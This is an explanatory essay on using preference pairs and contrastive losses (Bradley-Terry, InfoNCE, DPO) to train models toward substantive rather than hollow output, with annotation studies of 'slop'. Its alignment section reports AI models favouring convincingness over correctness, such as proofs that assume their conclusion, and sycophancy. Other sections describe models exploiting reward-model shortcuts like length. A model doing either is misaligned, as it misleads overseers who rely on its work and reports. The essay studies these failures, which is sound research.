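# Contrastive training to separate substantive from hollow model outputs, and how it can learn the wrong distinction

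## Background: contrastive training and hollow outputs

Contrastive training is a way to improve a language model using pairs of outputs. Developers mark the better output in each pair, then train a model either to tell the two apart or to write more like the better one. The technique became widely known with ChatGPT, and developers usually use it to make a model's answers helpful and pleasant to read. A more ambitious use would be to teach models to do the work a user asks for, instead of producing text that resembles it. Success depends on what a model learns from the pairs, which may not be what the labellers intended.

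Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a model why revenue fell 12 per cent in March although the number of orders rose 3 per cent. One answer uses the fact that revenue is the number of orders times the average order value to show that the average order must have shrunk by about 15 per cent (0.88 divided by 1.03 is 0.85). It then gives the likely causes, such as a discount code left running or a shift towards cheaper products, and the column of the sales export that would show which is responsible. The other answer is twice as long and has four bold headings. It contains the observation that revenue depends on many factors, advice to review pricing and marketing in a data-driven way, and a closing line about collaboration between teams. Nothing in the second answer is false, but it would apply to any shop in any month.

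The answer with the calculation is a substantive output because it gives the owner what they asked for, with content that is correct, relevant, specific and supported. The longer answer is a hollow output, which looks competent at first reading but lacks that content. People often call such text slop, but the word has a second meaning that causes a lot of trouble.

For contrastive training, a developer would store the two answers and the owner's question as a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Each training step then slightly changes the numbers inside a model so that it either gives the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one, or becomes more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one. Developers hope that, over many thousands of pairs, the model will learn whatever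 the chosen answers have in common.

The chosen answers may have several things in common. The labeller chose the first shop answer because of the calculation, but the label does not record that reason. The chosen answer is also shorter than the rejected one, has no bold headings and contains more digits. A property that makes an output better, such as correctness, is a core feature. A property that goes with the better label in the training data without making the output better is a spurious feature, and length is the usual example. If most chosen answers are short and free of headings, a model can learn a rule that predicts the labels quite well from those properties instead of the intended rule. Such a rule is called a shortcut, and it fails when a short, plain answer is wrong.

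### From a label to a number

To train on a pair, developers have to turn "this one is better" into a quantity that a computer can make smaller. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which applies it to pairs of reasoning traces, calls it the default objective for this kind of training. It needs a judge, meaning a model that scores or compares outputs. Here the judge takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score s. Bradley-Terry converts two scores into a probability:

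P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A more intuitive way to write the same formula is to assign each output a strength of e^s, so that A's probability of winning is its share of the combined strength, e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^s(A) gives the sigmoid form.

Say the judge gives the calculating shop answer 2.0 and the padded one 0.5. The margin, which is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one, is 1.5. The sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, so on these scores the calculating answer should win 82 comparisons in 100. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual label:

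loss = −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

In this example, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeller had picked the padded answer, the same scores would have given that label a probability of only 0.18, and the loss would have been 1.70. Developers average the loss over all the pairs and look for the judge that makes the average smallest, which is the same as looking for the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

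| Margin | Probability of the actual label | Loss | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, or how hard a training step pushes to widen the margin. It equals one minus the probability in the second column. Pairs the judge gets wrong therefore dominate the training, and pairs it already gets right by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. At a given margin, the push is the same whether the judge got the pair right by checking the arithmetic or by counting the words.

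*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula and adds that real data often violate them. One assumption is that only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so a high score does not mean that an output is good. When both outputs in a pair are hollow, one is still labeled chosen, and training raises its score above the other's just as it would for a substantive answer.

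Another assumption is that a single number determines every preference. Correctness and readability are combined into one score, which doesn't show how much each contributed. The remaining two assumptions are that preferences are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and that labels are independent of one another and of who did the labelling. A tired annotator who settles for the tidier-looking answer all afternoon violates the last assumption.

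The margin that minimises the loss reflects how reliably labellers choose A, not how much better A is. If labellers see the same pair many times and choose A in 82 per cent of cases, the best margin is about 1.5. If they choose A almost every time, it is much larger. An answer with a small cosmetic advantage that everybody notices can therefore get a larger margin than an answer with a large substantive advantage that only half the labellers notice.

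### Training a judge and training a writer

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, Lambert (2025) calls a loss contrastive when it is computed by comparing examples rather than from each example alone. Developers use such losses on two kinds of model.

The first is the judge, which can score outputs that no person has read once it has been trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers may use it to pick the best of several drafts or to filter a dataset. They may also use its scores as the reward in further training, in which case the judge is called a reward model. The second is the trained model, the language model whose behaviour developers want to change. In the classic sequence that Lambert describes, developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human preference data,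 and finally use the reward model to score the language model's outputs and reinforce those that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate judge.

Distinguishing the two uses makes faults easier to locate. A judge that has learned a shortcut ranks some outputs wrongly, and someone can find these errors by checking its choices. When the same judge supplies the reward, the model is trained to write new text that scores well, and that text may exploit the shortcut much more heavily than any output in the original pairs. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and names over-optimization as the constant danger, with length bias among the unexpected problems developers encounter.

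Instruction tuning, the stage before contrastive training, trains a model to predict the next word of texts that developers want it to imitate. Contrastive training works on whole responses and includes negative examples, so the model also gets evidence about what to avoid. This makes it attractive for getting rid of hollow output, because pairing a good report with a bad one can show how the bad one goes wrong, which a collection of good reports does not.

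Lambert's account of current practice gives some reason for caution about using preference pairs to teach substance, though. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle tastes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. For capability, he points to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance in domains where an answer can be checked. His account covers what developers mostly get out of preference training today and doesn't show that preference pairs can't teach anything else, but it does mean that the method's best-known successes are in style.

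### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, worry about hollow output when a laboratory asks its models how to make much stronger models safe. Abram Demski's blog post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025) builds on a scenario by John Wentworth in which a laboratory develops an AI that can speed up research and sets it to work on the alignment of superintelligence. Some of the AI's output is slop, which looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. Nobody can safely test a safety plan for a superintelligence by building one and watching it, since a failed test could be fatal. The laboratory mistakes a non-solution for a solution and goes on making its systems more powerful. This can happen without any AI scheming, that is, deceiving its developers on purpose. Wentworth thinks disaster would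 typically result from slop rather than scheming, and Demski finds this plausible.

Demski's own evidence comes from trying to use models in his mathematical research. When he described a technical problem and asked for a solution, he would get a proof that looked plausible, but close reading showed that one of its steps assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him. OpenAI's o1 seemed better to him only in that he needed longer to find the holes.

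He thinks this pattern of error needs explaining, because checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a model that is fluent in a field should be able to produce valid steps. He would have expected such a model to write many valid steps, perhaps with some accidental slips, and then fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, the proofs he saw reached the conclusion through an invalid step. From this he infers "a very high preference for convincingness over correctness" wherever the two conflict. This is one researcher's experience with a handful of models, and he says he isn't sure of the cause.

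The complaint about proofs also concerns models from early 2025, and models have become much better at mathematics since then. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that mathematicians still had to assess them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

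Demski had proposed a test for when he could no longer spot the flaws himself. He would ask the model for a machine-checkable version of the proof and count it as a failure if the model didn't produce one. About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). So the worst part of his complaint no longer holds for mathematics, at least where a formal proof exists. But he and Wentworth were worried about plans for making a superintelligence safe, which have no Lean version.

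One commenter under Demski's post argues that slop and power are not separate dimensions, and that an AI that produces slop is simply one that does not work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should too, so the runaway self-improvement in Wentworth's story would never start. The commenter also doubts that it matters how the AI fails. Whether it answers the alignment question with convincing nonsense or with "I don't know", the problem remains unsolved while somebody builds the dangerous system anyway.

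Demski replies that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short run and easily discard it if it fails. The AI itself can also train on the results. Long-run effects are much harder to check, so an idea that appears to work but causes trouble later passes these tests. On this account, an AI could be strong at tasks with fast feedback but sloppy when feedback comes late.

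Demski describes watching over a chat service as a developer tried a tool that builds whole applications from a prompt. After a few simple tests, the developer called it magic. Over the next few hours, the developer reported less and less excitement and concluded that the tool was suited mainly to the examples people try first. Demski extrapolates from this to cases where the disappointment takes months or years.

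The reply seems to answer the first half of the objection, because weakness that shows up at once differs in practice from weakness that shows up late, even if a perfect AI would have neither. Demski has less to say against the second half. He concedes that his position depends partly on "I don't know" being a much better answer than convincing slop. It would be better only if the people running the laboratory paid attention to it. He agrees with the commenter that if they are confident enough to ignore their own AI's doubts, it is a bad idea to share with them almost any research useful for building stronger AI.

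Demski would like to see a remedy that uses ideas from logical induction, a formal theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics. He does not propose contrastive training, and he calls the whole post conjectural. In the comments he says he suspects that current training methods elicit convincingness and sycophancy. If he is right, preference pairs may be part of the cause. A labeller who spends a few minutes on a pair gives the kind of early feedback that favours convincing text, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns that labeller's impressions into scores just as it would an expert's findings.

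### Poor thought and machine style

The shop owner's second answer was bad because it contained no analysis. It also had bold headings and an uplifting last line, which many readers now associate with chatbots. *On Slop*, an essay on the Substack Universal Prior, argues that the word "slop" conflates two separate faults. One is bad thought, which makes writing superficial, contradictory or incoherent and is much older than language models. The other is a register, the recognisable style of AI text, including its recurring words and, more recently, its cadences. Only bad thought makes an output hollow in the sense defined above. Annotation studies of slop have had to ask labellers about both.

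The two faults often occur together, so the essay considers it rational for readers to skip anything in the AI register, since it probably signals thoughtlessness. That may be a good policy for a reader with limited time, but in a training set the same correlation creates a shortcut. If the rejected outputs are hollow and also sound like a chatbot, a model can fit the labels by learning only the sound. The trained model would then write equally empty answers in fresher prose, and readers would lose the cue they had used to recognize them. *On Slop* similarly argues that removing only the verbal tells forces readers to learn new ones.

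The mathematical manuscripts show that poor writing and incorrect results can be separate faults. Infobae reports, in a passage about the quality of the writing, that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or correctable. Both may be right. If a preference pair set one of these papers against a well-written paper with a false theorem, the labeller would have to decide whether to judge the writing or the mathematics.

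A model can also confuse the two. *On Slop* describes a test that used a paragraph from an earlier post, about how improbable it is that Arnold Schwarzenegger reached the top in so many fields. The writer reduced the paragraph to four bullet points, had one model write it five times from those points, and had a second model pick the best version. The writer found the winner worse than the original and concluded that the second model seemed to reward sloppier prose, possibly because its training had taught it that such prose is good.

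The judge ranked the smoother paragraph first, but its reasoning is also flawed. According to the bullet points, correlations between traits weaken at the extremes. In the winning paragraph, this became the bolder and less accurate claim that an extreme value of one trait is almost no help in predicting the other. That is wrong for two normally distributed traits with a correlation of 0.5, because someone four standard deviations above average on one will, on average, be two above on the other.

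The essay's remedy was to replace the single judge's overall verdict with separate checks. A program counted known tells of the AI register, while a panel of model critics looked for defects of thought, each critic for a single kind. The writing model revised whatever the panel flagged, and the procedure rejected any revision that raised the count of tells. In a blind comparison on 40 other paragraphs, the essay's writer clearly preferred the results to a single rewrite by a leading model, and chose between them and the human originals at about the rate of chance. The writer was the only rater and had also built the procedure. The test recorded only which paragraph the writer preferred, so it doesn't show whether the gain was in thought or in style.

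## Labelling substance: what annotators would have to judge

Contrastive training can teach a model to prefer substantive outputs only if annotators can identify them consistently across thousands of pairs. Unlike the test in *On Slop*, a training set usually needs many annotators, and they have to mean roughly the same thing by "better".

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tested whether professional editors can make this judgement. They first asked 19 people from language technology, writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define slop and list its characteristics. Only 11 had come across the word before. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, six incoherence and five low information density. The researchers condensed the answers into seven codes under three themes.

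Information utility covers density (how much a text conveys for its length) and relevance (whether it addresses the task). In the annotation guide's example of irrelevance, someone asks how to improve a marathon time and the answer lists the health benefits of running. Information quality covers factuality and bias. Bias here includes the lack of a point of view where readers need one, as in a film review that gives only the star rating and the budget. Style quality covers structure (repetition and formulaic patterns), coherence and tone.

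Factuality, relevance and density fairly closely match three of the four properties of a substantive output. No code covers the fourth, support for the claims. Structure and tone belong mostly to the machine register, so an annotator who answers yes to "Is this slop?" may mean either of the two faults that *On Slop* separates.

Other definitions would make the annotator's job even harder. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) characterises slop by superficial competence without underlying substance, but also by how little effort it took to produce and how well it suits mass production. Annotators can't tell from a text how much effort went into it, so an annotator who tries to judge effort is guessing where the text came from.

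### How far three editors agreed

Shaib and colleagues hired copy-editors to apply the codes to 150 news articles, some written by people and some by models, and to 100 short passages answering real search queries. After a pilot with five editors, three editors with at least 15 years' experience each did the main annotation. Each article took about 10 to 15 minutes. The editor read it, said whether it was slop, and then highlighted faulty stretches of text (spans) and assigned codes to them. All three worked on the same 45 articles and 10 passages, so the agreement figures are based on 55 texts.

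The editors agreed fairly well on where the faults were. Span precision, the share of one editor's highlighted text that another editor also highlighted, was 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67 for the three pairs of editors. On whether a whole text was slop, they hardly agreed at all. Cohen's kappa was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

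On average, the editors called 36 per cent of the texts slop. Two people who applied the label at random at that rate would agree on 54 per cent of texts (0.36² + 0.64²). A kappa of 0.11 therefore means that two editors agreed on about 59 per cent, and a negative kappa means that they agreed less often than they would by chance.

Kappa is harsh on rare labels. If two editors each flag 5 per cent of texts, chance agreement is already above 90 per cent, and a few disagreements bring kappa close to zero. Shaib and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which for a yes-or-no label sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. In the 5 per cent case, that is only about 0.10. AC1 is fairer to rare faults, but editors can score highly on it by agreeing that a fault is absent. For the overall slop verdict it ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, so the choice of statistic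 does not rescue that label. The individual codes did better:

| Theme | Code | Kappa | AC1, all texts | AC1, news only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Information utility | Relevance | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Information quality | Factuality | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Information quality | Bias | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Style quality | Structure | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
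| Style quality | Coherence | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Style quality | Tone | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Shaib and colleagues treat an AC1 of 0.5 as the threshold for a dependable label. Labels for density, factuality, bias and coherence meet it, which suggests that labels for particular faults are a better basis than one verdict on the whole text. I would not rely too heavily on the threshold, though.

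No code has a kappa above 0.18. The first two editors agreed closely on density (AC1 0.94) and coherence (0.82), but agreement between either of them and the third was between 0.23 and 0.36. The third editor apparently found density problems in about half the texts, while the other two almost never did. For news texts taken alone, density and coherence fall below 0.5. Factuality stays high, but its three pairwise values (0.83, 0.17 and 0.30) average 0.43, which is hard to reconcile with the overall value of 0.75.

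The span figures also somewhat overstate how well the editors agreed. Span precision does not correct for chance, and the third editor marked about ten spans per text against the second editor's three, so some overlap was inevitable. Other studies found much less agreement. When two people marked errors in the same summaries for *Real-World Summarization* (2025), their overlap scores ranged from about 0.11 to 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match.

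Factuality is the most dependable code to train on, but the padded answer to the shop owner would pass a factuality check because it contained nothing false. Annotators would have to flag it under density, whose definition includes generic statements that could apply in almost any context. The third editor disagreed with the other two on that code.

### What drives the overall verdict

Shaib and colleagues fitted a regression to test which codes were associated with a verdict of slop. All seven were, and relevance, density and tone had the strongest associations. In news, the significant codes were density, relevance, bias, coherence and tone. In the search answers, which averaged 55 words, they were factuality and structure. The number of highlighted spans also correlated with the verdict (0.63 overall), partly because the instructions told editors to highlight spans once they had judged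 a text to be slop.

The editors weighed the faults differently. In news, density, relevance, factuality and bias predicted the first editor's overall label, only density predicted the second's, and no code significantly predicted the third's. The label therefore meant something different for each editor, and a judge trained on all three editors' labels would learn some average of their standards.

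Language models did badly at the same task. Given the full guide, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled between 3 and 8 per cent of texts as slop, while the editors labelled about 35 per cent. The models' kappa with the human labels was between −0.01 and 0.03, but this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the editors barely agreed with one another and no judge could have agreed well with all of them. The low rate of slop labels is better evidence of a fault in the models, at least in that generation.

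They were no better at finding the spans. GPT-5's character-level precision and recall stayed below 0.2 even when it was given five worked examples. A small model, Qwen-7B, reached about 0.3 after training on the task. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it found some fault in 80 per cent of the news articles, close to the editors' 82 per cent. But it mostly highlighted different text from the editors.

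Much cruder classifiers, which used only syntactic features such as sentence depth and the number of noun phrases, did slightly better than chance on the overall verdict. They ranked a slop text above a non-slop text 64 to 68 per cent of the time, beating classifiers built on vocabulary and on metrics that the researchers had matched to the codes. A judge could therefore partly predict this label without assessing the content.

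### One verdict, several scores or marked passages

A defender of overall labels could reply that Shaib and colleagues asked about one text at a time, whereas annotators of a preference pair choose the better of two texts, which people generally find easier. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this reply. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work products for 30 tasks at three quality levels, by prompting for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities. Then 51 practising lawyers either compared the outputs in pairs or scored them against a detailed rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

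The lawyers preferred the output from the higher quality level in 66.9 per cent of their comparisons, while rubric scores were higher for that output 54.2 per cent of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and completing a rubric took 4.7 minutes. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria were ties.

But the better outputs were also longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker outputs to be longer than the better ones, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66 per cent of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share of the 16.9-point advantage leaves a success rate of about 56 per cent, barely above the rubric's uncorrected figure. They caution that length may be part of quality in legal work, where covering an edge case takes words. This is a problem for a training set because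 nobody can tell from an overall label whether the lawyer valued the coverage of the edge case or just the extra length.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that an overall preference leaves out much of what experts judge about a report. Their five experts ranked reports that AI research tools had written on computer-science questions. Two experts agreed on which report in a pair was better, or that the two were tied, in 55 per cent of cases. In a second set-up, the experts also rated each report on separate dimensions, including whether it covered everything they expected. An automated judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences in only about 25 per cent of pairs, but matched their coverage ratings in 58 to 60 per cent. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage, while another expert gave more weight to whether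 citations backed the claims.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a case with the same pattern. Seven people all agreed that one response was warmer and the other more direct, but they split three to four on which was better. A dataset with only overall labels would record the split but not the two points on which everyone agreed.

With separate scores, a developer can train one judge for density and another for factuality, then decide explicitly how much each should count. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to each dimension just as it does to an overall preference. However, separate scores take longer to collect. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also gave separate ratings.

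A sensible compromise is to keep the comparison but have annotators make it separately for each dimension. They seem able to do this without letting a general impression decide every answer. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators regularly preferred one mathematical proof on some dimensions and the other on the rest, and pairs of annotators independently recorded ties where two proofs were similar.

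Span labels are more specific still because they locate the fault. A developer can use them to train a model to find bad passages, or ask an expert to rewrite those passages, which also yields training pairs. But unmarked text may still contain faults. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the model-made highlights that a manual check confirmed as correct had only 24 per cent strict overlap with the human ones. Training on human spans as if they were complete would therefore penalise a model for finding real faults that the annotator missed or didn't bother to mark.

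### What a majority vote can correct

The usual response to unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority. Suppose that three annotators each pick the substantive output 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three mediocre annotators together produce the right label 78.4 per cent of the time, and more annotators would raise that figure towards 100 per cent.

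The gain from voting depends entirely on the annotators' errors being independent. Suppose instead that in 30 per cent of pairs the hollow output is polished enough to mislead all three annotators, and that they judge every other pair correctly. Each annotator is still right 70 per cent of the time, but so is the majority, so voting corrects no errors. The annotators' agreement statistics would also be perfect, because they agree on every pair.

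Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose all annotators misjudge the same 20 per cent of pairs because of polish, and each is independently right on 87.5 per cent of the others. Individual accuracy is again 70 per cent. A majority vote of three annotators is right on 76.6 per cent of pairs, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 80 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that annotators share such weaknesses. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of model answers tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Low agreement can also mislead. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared the themes that people and language models had assigned to the same material, and had an expert judge the results without knowing who had produced them. For one theme on which people and models rarely agreed, the expert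 endorsed the models' choices 65 per cent of the time and the people's 23 per cent. High agreement is useful, but it doesn't replace checking the labels against the facts.

### Expertise and checking time

A developer could look for better annotators instead of more of them, but would need a way to identify them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5 per cent, and those who didn't scored 69.0. The paper attributes this to the recruitment platform's question about expertise, which did not make clear that it meant linguistics. Local student annotators scored 80.8, although English was not their first language. Self-description did not help identify good annotators, and a short test would have worked better.

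Even experts disagree when the material is hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) separated texts on which language models gave similar labels from texts on which they diverged. Subject experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the first group and 60 per cent on the second. Attentive non-experts showed much the same pattern, while crowd workers agreed less often even on the first group. Agreement also depends on which quality is being rated. Two experts rating emotional support for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 on one quality and 0.40 on another.

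Deeper expertise may reduce agreement with an automated judge. Hwang and colleagues had experts assess reports on questions near their field, and then on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. Agreement between the experts' combined ratings and the judge's fell from 66.7 to 58.7 per cent. Agreement on whether citations fully supported the claims fell from 63.3 to 53.3 per cent, possibly because specialists expect more support for a claim. When the experts reviewed their disagreements with the judge about relevance, they switched to its answer more often on the less familiar questions. The groups were tiny and the questions differed, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a developer who validates a judge against moderately expert annotators will overestimate how well it matches specialists.

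The evidence on checking time is thinner. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that feedback given straight after an interaction may overweight surface qualities and miss outcomes that emerge later. Demski was slow to find the holes in o1's proofs, which fits that argument. But none of the studies above had the same annotators judge the same pairs with more time and with less. Yang and colleagues' quick comparisons beat their slow rubrics, which at least shows that extra time doesn't help if annotators use it to apply criteria that fail to separate the texts.

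### What a usable dataset would record

The findings above suggest recording more than a prompt, two texts and a winner. For the shop question, an invented but realistic record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The owner's question, with the March figures |
| Both texts | The calculating answer (A) and the padded answer (B), in full |
| Verdict per dimension | Relevance: A. Density: A. Factuality: tie. Coherence: tie |
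| Annotator's expertise | Found 9 of 10 planted errors in a test on retail figures |
| Time spent checking | 6 minutes, including recalculating the average order value |
| Deeper check | A second analyst examined the sales export; all verdicts stood |

The dataset should record each annotator's verdicts separately, because the majority verdict alone doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous. It should also have a separate label for ties. If annotators had to pick a winner on factuality between two accurate answers, a judge trained on their verdicts would learn that one of the answers was false.

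A developer can reduce avoidable disagreement before the main labelling starts. Most disputes in Shaib and colleagues' pilot were about terminology and how much to mark, rather than the texts themselves. *Thomson* (2026) recommends having annotators label a calibration batch full of awkward cases and then discuss their disagreements, with a neutral expert to settle any deadlock so that the more persistent annotator doesn't win by default.

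Because the deeper check is expensive, a developer would probably fill in that field for only a sample. Even a sample can reveal whether the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose specialists recheck 200 pairs and overturn 40 verdicts. If the annotators had picked the longer text in 32 of those 40 but in only half of the other 160, length is a likely cause of the mistakes, and hiring more annotators with the same habit would not correct them. The method works only if the specialists can find the fault themselves, which becomes doubtful once hollow outputs are good enough to fool them too.

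## The training objectives and what each does to the model

A developer has to choose a training objective, the formula whose value, called the loss, training reduces. A bad choice can waste good labels, and no objective can correct wrong ones. For example, DPO, the best-known objective for training a language model directly on pairs, can make a substantive output less likely than it was before training even as the loss falls.

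A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That product is tiny for anything longer than a sentence, so training objectives use its logarithm.

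### One good output against several bad ones

The Bradley-Terry loss compares one chosen output with one rejected output. InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), compares one good example with any number of bad ones, called negatives. The common version, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets out, also divides each score by a temperature τ. Applied to a judge's scores, it is:

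loss = −ln [ e^(s(chosen)/τ) / (e^(s(chosen)/τ) + Σ e^(s(negative)/τ)) ]

The sum runs over all the negatives. With a single negative and τ = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry loss again.

Suppose the judge scores the shop answer that does the calculation 2.0 and the padded one 0.5, as before, and the developer adds three answers to unrelated questions, which score −2.0 each. With τ = 1, the chosen answer has a 78 per cent share of the total, so the loss is 0.25. A training step pushes the chosen score up with a force of 0.22, which is one minus its share, and pushes each negative down in proportion to its share. The downward push is 0.17 on the padded answer and 0.01 on each unrelated answer.

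The padded answer is a hard negative, one that the model currently scores close to the chosen output. It receives 80 per cent of the downward push, although it is only one of four negatives. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) derives this concentration on hard negatives from the gradient, the set of slopes that determines how a training step changes the model. A lower temperature strengthens the effect, and at τ = 0.5 the padded answer would receive 98 per cent of the push. In experiments on sentence representations, *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* (2024) found that almost all the weight shifted to the hardest negative as training went on.

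A hard negative can still have little effect if there are enough easy ones. If the developer used 1,000 unrelated answers instead of three, the padded answer would receive about 1 per cent of the push. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) measured a milder version of this in a model that learns from images and text. The hard negative's pull was more than 32 per cent of the positive example's in batches of 256, but less than 20 per cent in batches of 1,024. Smaller batches didn't solve the problem because they made the model worse overall.

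The choice of negatives determines which features the model has to learn. Van den Oord and colleagues prove that the best possible e^s is proportional to an example's probability under the source of good examples divided by its probability under the source of negatives. Features that are equally common in both sources cancel out, so the score rises with any feature that is common among the good examples and rare among the negatives, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

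In their speech experiments, a model was given part of a recording and had to pick the true continuation from a set that included negatives. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from what the model had learned. Accuracy was 57.3 per cent when the negatives came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6 per cent when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because a model can tell different speakers apart by voice, so it can do the task while learning less about the sounds. A developer who trains a judge against off-topic or ungrammatical negatives should likewise expect it to recognise topic and grammar but learn little about substance.

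Hard negatives have a drawback, though. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) calls for negatives that the model represents as similar to the good example but that are actually different from it. Without labels, nobody can guarantee that they are different, and the damage from mistaken negatives grows as the negatives get harder. Unreliable labels cause the same problem. The most convincing "hollow" text is also the most likely to be a substantive text that an annotator misjudged, and InfoNCE pushes its score down the most.

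### Pushing bad text down

Some developers only want a model to stop doing something. Welleck et al. proposed unlikelihood training for this purpose in 2020, to stop models from getting stuck in repetitive loops. They combined ordinary training with a penalty on unwanted tokens:

loss = −ln(1 − p(unwanted token))

The penalty needs only a list of bad tokens or texts. It is close to zero when the unwanted token is improbable and grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 1.

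Suppose a model has written "Take a" and gives "holistic" a probability of 0.50, "data-driven" 0.30 and "closer" 0.05. The penalty on "holistic" pushes its logit down with a force of 0.50 and pushes the other logits up with a combined force of 0.50, split in proportion to their current probabilities. "Data-driven", another cliché, therefore gets 0.30 of the upward push, while "closer" gets 0.05. The penalty carries no information about what the model should write instead, so it can't lead the model from a hollow sentence to a substantive one unless the substantive one was already the next most likely.

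A cruder method maximises the log-probability of the chosen text and minimises that of the rejected text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes it as a baseline called unlikelihood. It treats rare bad text very differently from the penalty −ln(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.001, the push from −ln(1 − p) is 0.001, whereas the push from minimising ln p is 0.999. Because ln p has no lower limit, the cruder method keeps pushing at nearly full strength however rare the token becomes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive objective of this kind could make a language model degenerate, and their own method adds a weight that prevents it.

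### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method looks for a language model whose outputs earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. A constant β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues use a known result about the best possible model for this goal, π*:

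π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an output, r(y) its reward and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z would require summing over every possible output to the prompt, so the formula is of little direct use. But anyone can rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both outputs in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining loss contains nothing that a computer can't calculate:

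loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

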